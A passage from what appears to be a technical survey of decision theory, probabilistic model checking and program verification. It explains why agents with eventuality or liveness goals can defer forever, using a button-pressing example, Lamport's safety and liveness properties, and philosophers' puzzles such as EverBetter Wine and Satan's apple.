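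For costs, Ross gives an example that can be pictured as a debt of $1 with no interest and no due date. Each day, the debtor either pays it or postpones payment. The optimal cost is 0, because the debtor can postpone forever. A debtor whose policy is always to pay immediately pays $1, and still pays $1 if they postpone for one day and then return to the policy. No single change helps, so the policy passes the reverse test although it is not optimal. The equation is w = min(w, 1), and every w from 0 to 1 solves it.

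The forward test gives the right answer for the debt, because paying would raise the lowest attainable cost from 0 to 1. It works for costs in general because an agent that preserves the optimal cost at every step has, on average, incurred no more than that cost after any number of steps, and so incurs no more over the whole future. With rewards, the same argument shows only that the agent collects no more than the optimal value on average, which doesn't rule out collecting nothing.

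This explains why choosing well at each step is enough for a safety goal but not for an eventuality goal. A safety goal can be expressed as a cost of 1 when the bad thing happens. Minimising the expected cost then maximises the chance that it never happens, so Strauch's result applies. An eventuality goal can be expressed as a reward of 1 when the good thing first happens, as Ross does for the gambler's target, but the problem is then one of maximising reward, not minimising cost. Relabelling the missing reward as a cost does not help, because an agent that never presses does not fail at any particular step, so there is no step at which to impose the cost.

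The reverse test would catch the agent that waits forever, but it is harder to use, because an agent must know what the policy will actually earn over the entire future. An agent that wrongly expects to press later would put the wrong number into the equation.

Ross also gives conditions that make each test valid in the setting where it can otherwise fail. For rewards, the forward test is valid if the expected optimal value of the agent's current state shrinks to zero, which is the equalizing condition. For costs, the reverse test is valid if the process must stop within a fixed number of steps, or if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy's choice in each state is strictly better than every alternative. The debtor's choice isn't strictly better, because paying today and paying tomorrow cost the same.

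An agent may also need to keep track of how long it has waited. In an example by Blackwell that Peerzada describes, a player at position n can cash in for 2ⁿ − 1 dollars or toss a fair coin. Heads moves the player to position n + 1, and tails ends the game with nothing. Tossing once more before cashing in raises the expected total from 2ⁿ − 1 to 2ⁿ − 1/2, and further tosses bring it as close to 2ⁿ as the player likes. A player who plans at the start to cash in after ten more tosses has an expected total within a tenth of a cent of 2ⁿ dollars.

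A stationary policy, which depends only on the current position, cannot do this from every starting point. If it cashes in at some position, a player who starts there gets a dollar less than the attainable value. If it never cashes in, the player gets nothing. The mathematician Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that the percentage loss can still be made small when the possible states can be listed, even in an infinite list, and their values are finite. For any share below 100%, such as 99%, some stationary policy earns at least that share of the attainable value from every state. In Blackwell's game, cashing in from position 10 onwards always earns at least 1023/1024 of the attainable value. Ornstein's result does not extend to every problem with too many states to list. He constructed one in which the player can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as they like from every ordinary state,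 but every stationary policy has less than a 1/2 chance of reaching it from at least one of those states.

### How continuity makes both tests valid

In 1983 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced a condition for games, now called continuity at infinity, under which both tests work. It is the horizon version of continuity from the background section, which has a horizon of T steps for each margin ε.

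The forward test then works because an agent's choices after step T can lower its value by at most ε. If the agent preserves the optimal value for T steps, its best continuation is still worth the optimal value on average, so the agent comes within ε of that value however it acts afterwards. This holds for every ε, and therefore a policy that always preserves the optimal value is optimal.

The reverse test works for a different reason. Suppose no single change to policy f ever helps, but some other policy g is better than f by 2ε.

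1. Follow g for the first T steps and then switch to f. The switch loses at most ε, so this mixed policy is still better than f.
2. The mixed policy departs from f only during the first T steps. Replace its choices at step T with those of f. This cannot make it worse, because no single change to f helps.
3. Do the same at step T − 1, then at step T − 2, and so on back to step 1. What remains is f itself.
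4. So f is at least as good as the mixed policy, which contradicts step 1.

Game theorists call this result the one-shot deviation principle. Step 1 of the proof fails for the debt, because a debtor who postpones for T days and then pays saves nothing, however large T is.

The forward test needs only upper semicontinuity, which means that the ceiling on what the agent can still achieve converges to what it gets. The reverse test needs only lower semicontinuity, which means that the floor does. A sum of nonnegative rewards is always lower semicontinuous, because the rewards collected so far form a floor that rises to the total. A utility that subtracts nonnegative costs is always upper semicontinuous, because the costs incurred so far lower the ceiling to the final utility. This explains why Blackwell's and Strauch's results are mirror images. Requiring continuity, which combines both properties,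 allows an agent to use either test but rules out the any-time utility.

Continuity also determines whether finite problems are a good guide to infinite ones. In *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008, reprinting their 1983 paper) show that equilibria of an infinite game are limits of approximate equilibria of games cut off after finitely many steps. Without continuity this can fail. Under the any-time utility, pressing at the last step is a perfect plan for every cut-off game, but as the cut-off moves later, these plans converge to the plan of never pressing, which is the worst plan in the infinite game.

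### Software that stalls in a loop

The extra solutions of the optimality equation also cause errors in software. Engineers use programs such as PRISM and Storm to calculate the probability that a system reaches a given state, for example to check a robot's motion plan. These programs often use value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to an estimate. Starting from 0, the estimate rises towards the correct value, but engineers cannot tell from the estimate alone how large the remaining error is.

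Many programs therefore stop when the estimate barely changes, which can be much too early. Suppose that at each step a system has a one in ten million chance of reaching its target and the same chance of failing permanently. It eventually reaches the target with probability 1/2. But the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.000001 returns this estimate instead of 1/2.

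One improvement is to run a second estimate downwards from 1 and stop when the two are close, but this method fails when there are loops because the upper estimate stalls, as described in the background section. If pressing the button succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the game, the lower estimate reaches 1/2 after one update while the upper one stays at 1. An agent that trusts the upper estimate waits, because it values waiting at 1 and pressing at 1/2.

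The loop can include several states. In *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) give an example with two states that lead to each other, where each state's upper estimate stays at 1 because the other's does. They prove that when one agent controls such a loop, every number from the value of its best exit up to 1 solves the equation.

Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege, and independently Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues, found a fix for single-agent problems. The program first finds end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever and can travel from any state to any other. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, it then replaces each end component with a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out. This does not change the best attainable probability of reaching the target, because all states in the component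 have the same value, since the agent can travel from any of them to the best exit, and staying inside forever never reaches the target. After the merger, every policy eventually reaches either the target or a permanent failure, and the equation has only one solution.

For the button, merging removes the option to wait and leaves v = 1/2. For an example that converges more slowly, suppose the only exit from a loop succeeds, fails permanently or returns to the loop, each with probability 1/3. After merging, the upper estimates are 1, 2/3, 5/9 and 14/27, and the lower estimates are 0, 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27. The gap shrinks by two thirds with each update, so the program can stop at any chosen precision.

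Merging helps the program find a policy as well as the value. In the original button game, pressing and waiting are tied even when the program has the correct value of 1/2, so a program that breaks ties badly could recommend waiting forever. The merged game avoids this because the agent has to leave. Another remedy is to remember which action first raised the lower estimate above 0, which for the button is pressing. Program verifiers use ranking functions to prove that something eventually happens, and these similarly rule out endless loops by requiring a quantity to fall at every step.

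Merging states can give wrong answers when an opponent controls some of them. Suppose the opponent can steer play towards an exit worth 0.3 or another worth 0.6. States from which the opponent can force the worse exit are worth 0.3, while a state next to the better exit may be worth 0.6, so the program should not merge them. It cannot always separate them in advance, because it has only estimates of what the exits are worth, and the estimates for two equally valuable exits may never be exactly equal.

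Kelmendi and colleagues instead leave the states separate and "deflate" their upper estimates. The program uses its current lower estimates to guess which states form a loop that the opponent cannot usefully break up, then reduces their upper estimates to that of the best exit available to the player who wants to reach the target. It repeats this as the estimates improve, so it never has to fix a grouping. They prove that the upper and lower estimates always meet in the limit.

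The extra work was small in most of the tests, but not all. On a model with 34,954 states and 17,477 such loops, the new method took 59 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for standard value iteration without guarantees. A variant that used simulation to decide which states mattered took 4 seconds and explored only 570 states.

Later algorithms cover more kinds of problem. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives the first reliable stopping rules for games with total or long-run average rewards, and *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) covers games in which players move at the same time. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) extends the approach to systems with unknown probabilities. For single-agent problems, *A Formally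 Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the two-sided method and the merging step, and an implementation that accounts for rounding errors.

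## 1977 to 2025: program verification separates safety from liveness

Computer scientists arrived at the same division while trying to prove that programs work. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove that any answer given by a program running on its own is correct, and that the program eventually stops. In 1973 Leslie Lamport began writing algorithms for several processes that run at once and share data. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few of these algorithms were supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both kinds of proof.

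Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the names safety and liveness for two kinds of program property. A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something does happen. In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property would be that the consumer eventually receives every message. If neither process ever runs, the program has the safety property but not the liveness property.

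### Closed, open and dense goals

The 1977 definitions were informal. Lamport made safety precise in 1984, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave general definitions of both safety and liveness. As in the background section, a goal is a safety goal if every failure is already certain after some finite prefix. A goal is a liveness goal if every finite prefix has at least one successful continuation, so the agent has not irreparably failed at any step. Alpern and Schneider argue that any broader definition of liveness would include goals that are partly about safety, because reaching a prefix with no successful continuation would be an irreparable bad event. The only goal in both classes is the trivial one that every history satisfies.

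The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin proposed the topological reading, in which safety goals are the closed sets of histories and liveness goals are the dense sets. A set is dense if every history has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. For example, the history in which the agent never presses the button fails the goal "press at some time", but a history that differs only by a press at step 1,001 satisfies it, and the distance between the two is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

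A liveness goal differs from an eventuality goal, which is an open set, meaning that every successful run has a finite prefix that guarantees success. A liveness goal is a dense set, meaning that no finite prefix guarantees failure. The table compares six goals. In the last two, the button springs back after each press, so the agent can press it again.

| Goal | Safety goal (closed)? | Eventuality goal (open)? | Liveness goal (dense)? |
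|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | Yes | No | No |
| Press by step 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Press at some time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Press at some time, without sounding the alarm first | No | Yes | No |
| Press infinitely often | No | No | Yes |
| Press only finitely often | No | No | Yes |

"Press at some time" is dense as well as open because, whatever the agent has done so far, it can still press at the next step. Because the property is dense, no moment of deferral violates it, even after a million waits.

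Density depends on the button continuing to work. If the button can jam permanently, a prefix in which it jams before a press has no successful continuation. The goal is still open but no longer dense, and the agent also has a safety goal, which is to press the button before it jams.

"Press infinitely often" is dense because the agent can always start pressing at every step. It is not open, because no finite number of presses guarantees another one, so an agent with this goal can press a thousand times and then begin to defer.

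As the background section noted, a deadline turns "press at some time" into a safety goal. Lamport's teaching text *Session 9 Liveness* points out that even a deadline a billion years away does this. Lamport also answers the objection that a promise without a deadline is useless. He argues that working out exactly how long a program takes is often not worth the effort, and that a program that never finishes certainly won't finish within a billion years. Liveness is a practical compromise for a programmer who will check speed separately, but it offers less protection against an agent that has no reason to hurry.

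### Every goal combines a safety goal and a liveness goal

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every goal is the intersection of a safety goal and a liveness goal, so a history meets the original goal exactly when it meets both of the others. Let P be the set of histories that meet the original goal.

1. Let C be the set of histories whose every prefix has some continuation in P. Every member of P is in C. A history outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and then no continuation of that prefix is in C. So C is a safety goal.
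2. Let L consist of all the histories in P and all the histories outside C.
3. A history in both C and L must be in P, because the other members of L are outside C. Every history in P is in both C and L. So P is the intersection of C and L.
4. Take any prefix. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and are therefore in L. Either way the prefix has a continuation in L, so L is a liveness goal.

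For a program that should stop with a correct answer, the two parts are Floyd's two facts. For "press at some time, without sounding the alarm first", C requires that the alarm never sounds before the first press. An agent that waits forever without sounding the alarm meets this requirement, and only the liveness part rules it out.

The set C is the smallest safety goal that contains P, so it captures every part of P that a check on finite prefixes can enforce. For "press at some time", C is the set of all histories, so a supervisor who steps in only when failure has become certain would never step in.

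Plotkin was nevertheless unhappy with the definition of liveness, because the intersection of two liveness goals may not be a liveness goal. "Press infinitely often" and "press only finitely often" can each be met after any prefix, but no history meets both. Alpern and Schneider used pairs like this to show that every goal is also the intersection of two liveness goals, if there are at least two possible states. Even "never press" is the intersection of "never press, or press at every step from some point on" and "wait at every step from some point on". So an agent may be unable to meet all its goals even if each one is a liveness goal.

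This can't happen with two goals that are both open and dense. After any prefix, the agent can achieve the first goal and then the second. For example, an agent that must eventually press a red button and a blue button can always still do both, provided that pressing one doesn't disable the other.

### Invariants and ranking functions

Safety and liveness require different kinds of proof. For example, a program might have ten tasks to finish before it presses the button. It keeps two numbers, *todo* and *done*, which start at 10 and 0. At each step, if *todo* is above 0, the program subtracts 1 from *todo* and adds 1 to *done*. If *todo* is 0, it presses the button.

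Suppose we want to prove that *done* never exceeds 10, which is a safety property. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The statement "*done* is at most 10" isn't enough, because it also allows a state the program never reaches, with *done* = 10 and *todo* = 5, and the next step from there would make *done* 11. The stronger statement "*done* + *todo* = 10, and *todo* is not negative" works because it is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies that *done* is at most 10.

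Lamport calls such a statement an inductive invariant. He thinks understanding why an algorithm is correct requires knowing its inductive invariant, because what a program does next depends on its current state and not on its past.

To prove that the program eventually presses the button, we need a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Here *todo* is a ranking function because it falls by 1 at each step before the press and cannot go below 0, so the press comes at step 11.

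If the program may also wait at any step, leaving both numbers unchanged, the safety proof still works, because any statement that was true of the two numbers stays true. The liveness proof fails because *todo* no longer falls at every step. It should fail, since the program can now wait forever. No invariant can rule out waiting forever, because a program that waits in an acceptable state stays in an acceptable state. The thrifty gambler of the previous section has the same problem. "The best attainable value is still 1" is an invariant, and it stays true while the gambler does nothing.

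Programmers had long used invariants for safety and ranking functions for liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, proved that the match is not a coincidence, at least for a large class of goals. They describe a goal by a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a history one step at a time and accepts it if the machine enters certain "accepting" states infinitely often. If the machine is deterministic, so that each history takes it along a single path, it can reject a history in two ways:

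- The machine reaches a step for which it has no move. This corresponds to a bad event at a definite time.
- From some step on, the machine stays forever among states that are not accepting. This corresponds to a good event that never comes.

For a safety goal, every state of the machine can be counted as accepting without changing the goal. The machine then rejects only when it has no available move, so a proof only has to show that a move is always available, and invariants are enough for that. For a liveness goal, a move is always available, so the proof has to show that the program cannot keep the machine among non-accepting states forever. Alpern and Schneider do this with a quantity that falls at every step inside such a group of states, and the machine must leave the group by the time the quantity reaches 0. If the goal is to press infinitely often, the quantity can rise after each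 press, as long as it then falls until the next one.

Liveness proofs need invariants too. The argument about *todo* relied on the invariant that *todo* is a whole number and never negative. Owicki and Lamport combine the two kinds of reasoning in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, using temporal logic. This logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", and Amir Pnueli had brought it to computer science in 1977.

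### When "eventually" implies a deadline

The program with ten tasks presses by step 11, although the goal has no deadline. More generally, suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. If every run, meaning every history the policy can produce, eventually contains a press, then there is a number k such that every run contains a press by step k.

The proof uses the compactness argument from the background section:

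1. Suppose there is no such k. Then for every length, the policy can produce a prefix of that length without a press.
2. Each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, so by compactness there is an endless history that agrees with some of these press-free prefixes for any given number of steps. It contains no press.
3. The policy can produce every prefix of this history, so it is a run. But every run contains a press, which is a contradiction.

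So a policy that is certain to press at some time is also certain to press by some deadline k, and in this sense it meets a safety goal too. But k depends on the policy. "Press at step 1,000" and "press at step 1,000,000" both qualify, and no single deadline covers all such policies. The proof also doesn't give a value for k. If the agent and its surroundings have only N possible joint states before the press, and what can happen next depends only on the current state, then k is at most N. A longer delay would revisit some state, and whatever happened between the two visits could then repeat forever without a press.

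The result depends on each of its conditions. Lamport's 1977 paper contains a tiny program that starts with some positive whole number n and counts down to 0. It always stops, and its stopping time is easy to work out for any given n, but no single deadline covers every n. The program's first step has infinitely many possible outcomes, so step 2 of the proof fails.

Certainty also has to mean that the agent presses in every run, not merely with probability 1. An agent that tosses a coin at each step and presses on the first heads will press with probability 1. But the coin could land tails forever, so there is no deadline by which the agent must have pressed. There are only deadlines it is very likely to meet. For example, the chance that it has not pressed after 20 tosses is less than one in a million.

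### How fairness removes the deadline

Suppose two processes share a computer. One has a single step, pressing the button, and the other ticks forever like a clock. A scheduler decides which process moves next. If the scheduler always picks the clock, the first process never presses the button.

Programmers usually exclude such runs by assuming that the scheduler is fair. Weak fairness means that a step that stays continuously possible eventually happens. The press stays possible until it occurs, so every weakly fair run contains a press. But the scheduler can pick the clock any finite number of times first, so there is no deadline for the press, even though each step has only two possible outcomes.

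The proof of the deadline result fails at its last step. The endless history without a press still exists, but it is unfair, so the fairness assumption excludes it. The fair runs do not form a topologically closed set, because a sequence of fair runs in which the press comes later and later can converge to an unfair run. Lamport notes that fairness is itself a liveness property, because nobody can tell from a finite part of a run that the scheduler has been unfair.

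Some programs need a stronger assumption than weak fairness. Suppose several processes compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and one process waits while the others take and release it over and over. The waiting process could take the lock each time it is free, but weak fairness does not guarantee that it ever will, because the lock never stays free. In Lamport's teaching text, an automatic checker finds a run in which one process waits forever for this reason. Strong fairness excludes this run by requiring a step to happen eventually if it becomes possible infinitely often.

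A numerical limit on unfairness restores the deadline. In his 1977 paper, Lamport assumes that no process runs more than a fixed number of times faster than another, and derives time limits from this. In the clock example, if the scheduler never picks the clock more than five times in a row, the press comes by step 6. Such a limit is a safety property of the scheduler, so the permitted runs form a closed set and the compactness proof applies again.

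We can reasonably assume that a scheduler is fair if engineers built it to give each process a turn, but assuming fairness of the agent's own decision to press would be circular. Pressing remains possible for as long as the agent defers, so weak fairness would mean that the agent eventually presses, which is what we wanted to prove.

### Why no rule can permit every successful plan

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) gives two reasons an engineer may want to give a controller as much freedom as possible instead of a single plan. If a fault temporarily prevents one action, a controller with more options can take another. Engineers also have more room to refine the design later.

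In a game on a finite graph, two players move along the edges forever. A strategy may allow a player several moves at each turn, and it is winning if the player wins whichever allowed moves they choose and whatever the opponent does. A most permissive winning strategy would allow every play that any winning strategy allows.

For a safety goal, such a strategy exists and is easy to compute. The algorithm starts with all the positions that are not bad in themselves. It then removes any position where it is the player's turn and every move leads outside the set, or where it is the opponent's turn and some move does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining positions are the winning region, from which the player can win. The most permissive winning strategy allows every move that stays in this region. It cannot lose, because the play never reaches a bad position. No winning strategy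 could allow more, because the opponent can force a loss from any position outside the region.

For an eventuality goal, the same rule can fail, because the button agent can wait forever without leaving the winning region.

A cleverer rule cannot solve this problem. The strategy "wait n times and then press" wins for every n, so a most permissive strategy would have to allow every finite sequence of waits. It would then also allow waiting forever, because it would never forbid another wait. Bernet and colleagues use this argument to prove that a most permissive winning strategy exists only if every endless path within the winning region wins, which makes the game in effect a safety game.

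A rule that lists the allowed moves after each prefix permits a closed set of histories, meaning that if every prefix of a history obeys the rule, so does the whole history. Such a rule can therefore match a safety goal exactly. For the eventuality goal "press at some time", any such rule must either allow the one history that fails, in which the agent never presses, or forbid some that succeed.

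Bernet and colleagues accept the loss of some successful histories and look for a winning strategy that allows everything allowed by any memoryless winning strategy, meaning one whose allowed moves depend only on the current position. In one of their examples, a player circles among three positions and wins by passing through one of them only finitely often. The player can break the circuit at either of two places. A winning strategy that leaves both options open needs memory, such as a count of how often the player has passed through the unwanted position, and it can allow another circuit if the count is below 5. A limit of 6 would allow more, and any limit can be raised, so no winning strategy is the most permissive.

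Their general method adds counters of this kind to the game and treats an overflow as a bad event, which turns the game into a safety game. For the button, a counter would limit how often the agent may wait. The enlarged game can be exponentially bigger than the original, but the algorithm needs to store only one counter setting per position. Its running time matches the best bounds known in 2002 for the simpler task of finding the winning region.

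For the same class of games, *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead scores a strategy by the average number or weight of the moves it blocks. It proves that finding the best score is in both NP and coNP, so the problem is unlikely to be among the hardest in NP.

### Safety and liveness for numerical utilities

All of these goals are either met or not met, whereas a utility function can take many values. In 2023 Thomas Henzinger, Nicolas Mazzocchi and Ege Saraç extended safety and liveness to utilities with numerical values, and the later work of Boker and colleagues incorporates their results. The safe utilities in the 2023 work are the upper semicontinuous ones from the background section. Under its new definition of liveness, a utility is live if, along every history worth less than the top value, the ceiling stays above the actual value by a margin that never shrinks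 to zero.

The any-time utility is live because an agent that never presses gets 0, even though 1 remains attainable at every step. The later-is-better utility is neither safe nor live. It is not live because pressing at step 5 fixes the value at 5/6, which immediately lowers the ceiling to that value.

Boker and colleagues prove that every utility is the minimum of a safe utility and a live one. The safe part is the safety closure from the background section. The live part keeps the original value wherever the closure has changed it, and takes the top value everywhere else. The four button utilities split as follows:

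| Utility | Safe part | Live part |
|---|---|---|
| Never-press | The utility itself | 1 for every history |
| Any-time | 1 for every history | The utility itself |
| Later-is-better | n/(n+1) for pressing at step n, 1 for never pressing | The any-time utility |
| Sooner-is-better | The utility itself | 0.9 for every history |

The later-is-better utility is difficult because of how its safe and live parts combine. Never pressing is best for the safe part, while any history with a press is best for the live part. No history is best for both, and the minimum of the two parts has no best history. So a utility can lack a maximum even when each of its parts has one.

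Each class has a dual. The co-safe utilities are the lower semicontinuous ones, and when success is worth 1 and failure 0, they correspond exactly to the eventuality goals. A utility that is both safe and co-safe is continuous, so it has a single horizon for all histories. For an all-or-nothing goal, some fixed number of steps must then determine the value to within 1/2, and since the value can only be 0 or 1, those steps determine it completely. An agent whose utility must be continuous can therefore have an all-or-nothing goal only if a fixed deadline settles it.

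Loosening the definition of safety can fail to prevent endless deferral. One looser definition only requires that, for each value higher than the actual one, some finite prefix rules that value out. Boker and colleagues compare the two definitions with an example that, in terms of the button, makes a press at step n worth n and never pressing worth 0. After 100 waits, the agent can no longer get any reward from 1 to 100. If it keeps waiting, each positive reward eventually becomes impossible, so this utility meets the looser definition. Yet after any number of waits, the rewards still available have no upper limit, and there is no best time to press.

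The theory also applies to utilities that software can handle, which a finite automaton computes by combining weights on its transitions. A program can split such a utility into its safe and live parts in polynomial time for the standard ways of combining weights, including discounted sums and long-run averages. Checking whether a utility is already safe can be much harder. Boker and colleagues' method may need exponential memory to do this for long-run averages.

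Long-run averages are at the opposite extreme from continuous utilities. Changing any finite number of steps at the start of a history does not change its average, and Boker and colleagues prove that every utility with this kind of independence is both live and co-live (the mirror image of live). For example, suppose an agent's utility is the long-run average of its rewards, which are 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it rests. Whatever it does for the first million steps, it can still end up with an average of 1 or 0. It can therefore put off work for any finite time without lowering the average it can achieve, and nobody can infer anything about its final average from a finite record of its behaviour.

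## 1983 to 2020: philosophers ask when to stop if waiting always pays more

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when someone should drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. Suppose that opening the wine in year n is worth n/(n+1) and never opening it is worth 0, as with the later-is-better utility for the button. Each year is then better than the one before, so someone who always waits for a better year never drinks the wine.

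The comparisons are all correct, but in each one waiting is worth more only if the drinker eventually opens the bottle, and a drinker who always waits never does. In year 5, opening the bottle is worth 5/6. Waiting is worth 6/7 if the drinker opens it in year 6, but nothing if they never open it.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes the same mistake in a related puzzle. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, and as he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he stays another day. He accepts every offer and so spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept.

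Correct predictions don't fully solve the wine puzzle, though. A drinker who can foresee their own behaviour should open the bottle if they would never open it later, and should otherwise wait. Nobody can follow this rule in every year. Suppose a drinker following the rule would open the bottle in year 6. Then, if they waited, they would not open it in year 7 or any later year. But in year 7 they would have no later opening to wait for, so by the rule they should open it that year after all. And if they would never open the bottle, they should open it in year 1.

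The rule resembles Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences in which each one reads "All later sentences are untrue." Bacon (2011) uses such a rule to show that an agent may be able to act rationally at any single point in an endless sequence, but not at every point.

### An apple that Eve takes with her eyes open

Arntzenius and colleagues' best-known puzzle is harder, because the victim can foresee everything. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a version with numbers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, which are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the whole. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units.

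Taking the first k pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ᵏ, refusing everything is worth 0, and taking everything is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Satan argues that Eve should take each piece whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't make her lose the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Eve agrees each time, takes every piece and loses the Garden.

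Taking a piece is better whatever Eve does later, whereas waiting in the wine puzzle is better only if the drinker later stops. Eve can therefore know that she is heading for −9 and still see nothing wrong with taking the next piece. Her goal is to take pieces only finitely often, which is a liveness goal, so she can't attribute her loss to any single piece.

To get from the single pieces to the whole apple, Satan needs another premise, which depends on how Eve decides. If she chooses her whole selection at once, he needs the principle that the best option for each part belongs in the best whole. Arntzenius and colleagues show why this seems obvious. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and the green trousers are better than any others whatever else they wear. Some outfit is best, because there are only finitely many, and it must include the green trousers, since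 swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best selection, so this proof fails at its first step, and rationality doesn't require her to take any particular piece.

If Eve decides piece by piece, Satan's argument depends on the premise that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse, because 0 is better than −9. But if she is sure that there is no influence, she can treat her other choices as fixed, and Satan's argument works for every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this case rationality requires Eve to lose the Garden.

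The verdict is slightly softer under Bacon's distinction, because rationality requires Eve to take each piece but not to take them all. That may clear the theory of a contradiction, but Eve still ends up outside the Garden.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) describes such cases in general terms and calls them discontinuity at infinity, a failure of upper semicontinuity. The values of the selections "first piece", "first two pieces" and so on approach 1, but the selections themselves converge to the selection worth −9. The paper also points out that someone like Eve is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leads to a sure loss, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

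### Binding oneself to a plan

Eve would be safe if she could irrevocably commit to taking only the first million pieces. No commitment is best, because a million and one pieces would be slightly better than a million, but this one would keep her in the Garden with almost all of the apple. An ordinary resolution isn't enough, because after a million pieces she can change her mind, and Satan's argument for taking the next piece is just as strong as before.

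People more often want to bind themselves because they expect their preferences to change. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) model ordinary procrastination as the result of present bias, which gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort, each day's delay loses 2 units of benefit, and a person gives everything after today half weight. Doing the task today counts as a loss of 6, while doing it tomorrow counts as a loss of only (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The comparison is the same every day, so a person who doesn't foresee this always expects to do the task the next day and never does it. Someone who does foresee it may wait a little, but would rather do the task now than wait four days, which counts as a loss of (6 + 8)/2 = 7. O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that an attractive extra option can make procrastination worse, as when someone puts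 off joining a pension plan because they intend to study all the investments first. Eve's problem is different because she wants the same things throughout and has no weakness of will.

A commitment that almost always holds is no better for Eve than none. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece by accident, independently of the others, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

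Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent who can't bind herself may come to ruin without being irrational. To make this more plausible, they replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 knows that her advice won't affect anyone else's, so she should recommend taking piece 37. Every other adviser should likewise recommend taking her own piece, so none of them makes a mistake, though they cannot coordinate.

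Meacham objects that this excuses the theory too easily. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem. Her success there is no evidence that the theory gives good advice in the original problem. Similarly, we don't excuse a decision theory's bad advice just because an omniscient agent would have done better. Meacham grants that the excuse would work if no decision rule could save an agent who cannot bind herself, but he shows that some rules can.

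### Judging whole policies

Meacham calls one of these rules cohesive decision theory. The agent compares complete strategies, each of which specifies a choice in every situation it could face, and follows the one with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs and values. The agent needs no willpower or earlier promise to do this. "Take 20 pieces and then refuse" is worth almost 1, while "take every piece" is worth −9, so Eve never takes them all if she follows this rule.

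Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms that apply only to whole sequences of choices. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, and that if each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticise. At piece 21, Eve's strategy requires her to give up some apple, and she gets nothing in return if her choice has no influence on the others. Meacham's answer to a related complaint also applies here. Calling Eve's refusal unreasonable assumes that the standard theory is right about what is reasonable, which is the point in dispute.

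Arntzenius and colleagues test their view on a man called Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so Fred is always indifferent. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They argue that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this would have made success more likely, he was irrational not to form it. If he could not, he made no irrational choice. This seems a large concession to the other side, because the value of the whole sequence makes the intention worth forming.

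Policies have a further problem, because Eve has no best strategy. Meacham therefore allows any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit, but he notes that this rule permits Eve to stop without requiring it. If stopping after 20 pieces is good enough, so is stopping after any larger number. Taking the next piece always agrees with some acceptable strategy, so Eve could take every piece without ever making a choice that all acceptable strategies forbid. Program verifiers met the same obstacle when they looked for a rule that permits every successful plan. To be safe, Eve must pick one strategy and keep to it. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each proposed theories on which an agent who has planned to stop ought to carry out the plan.

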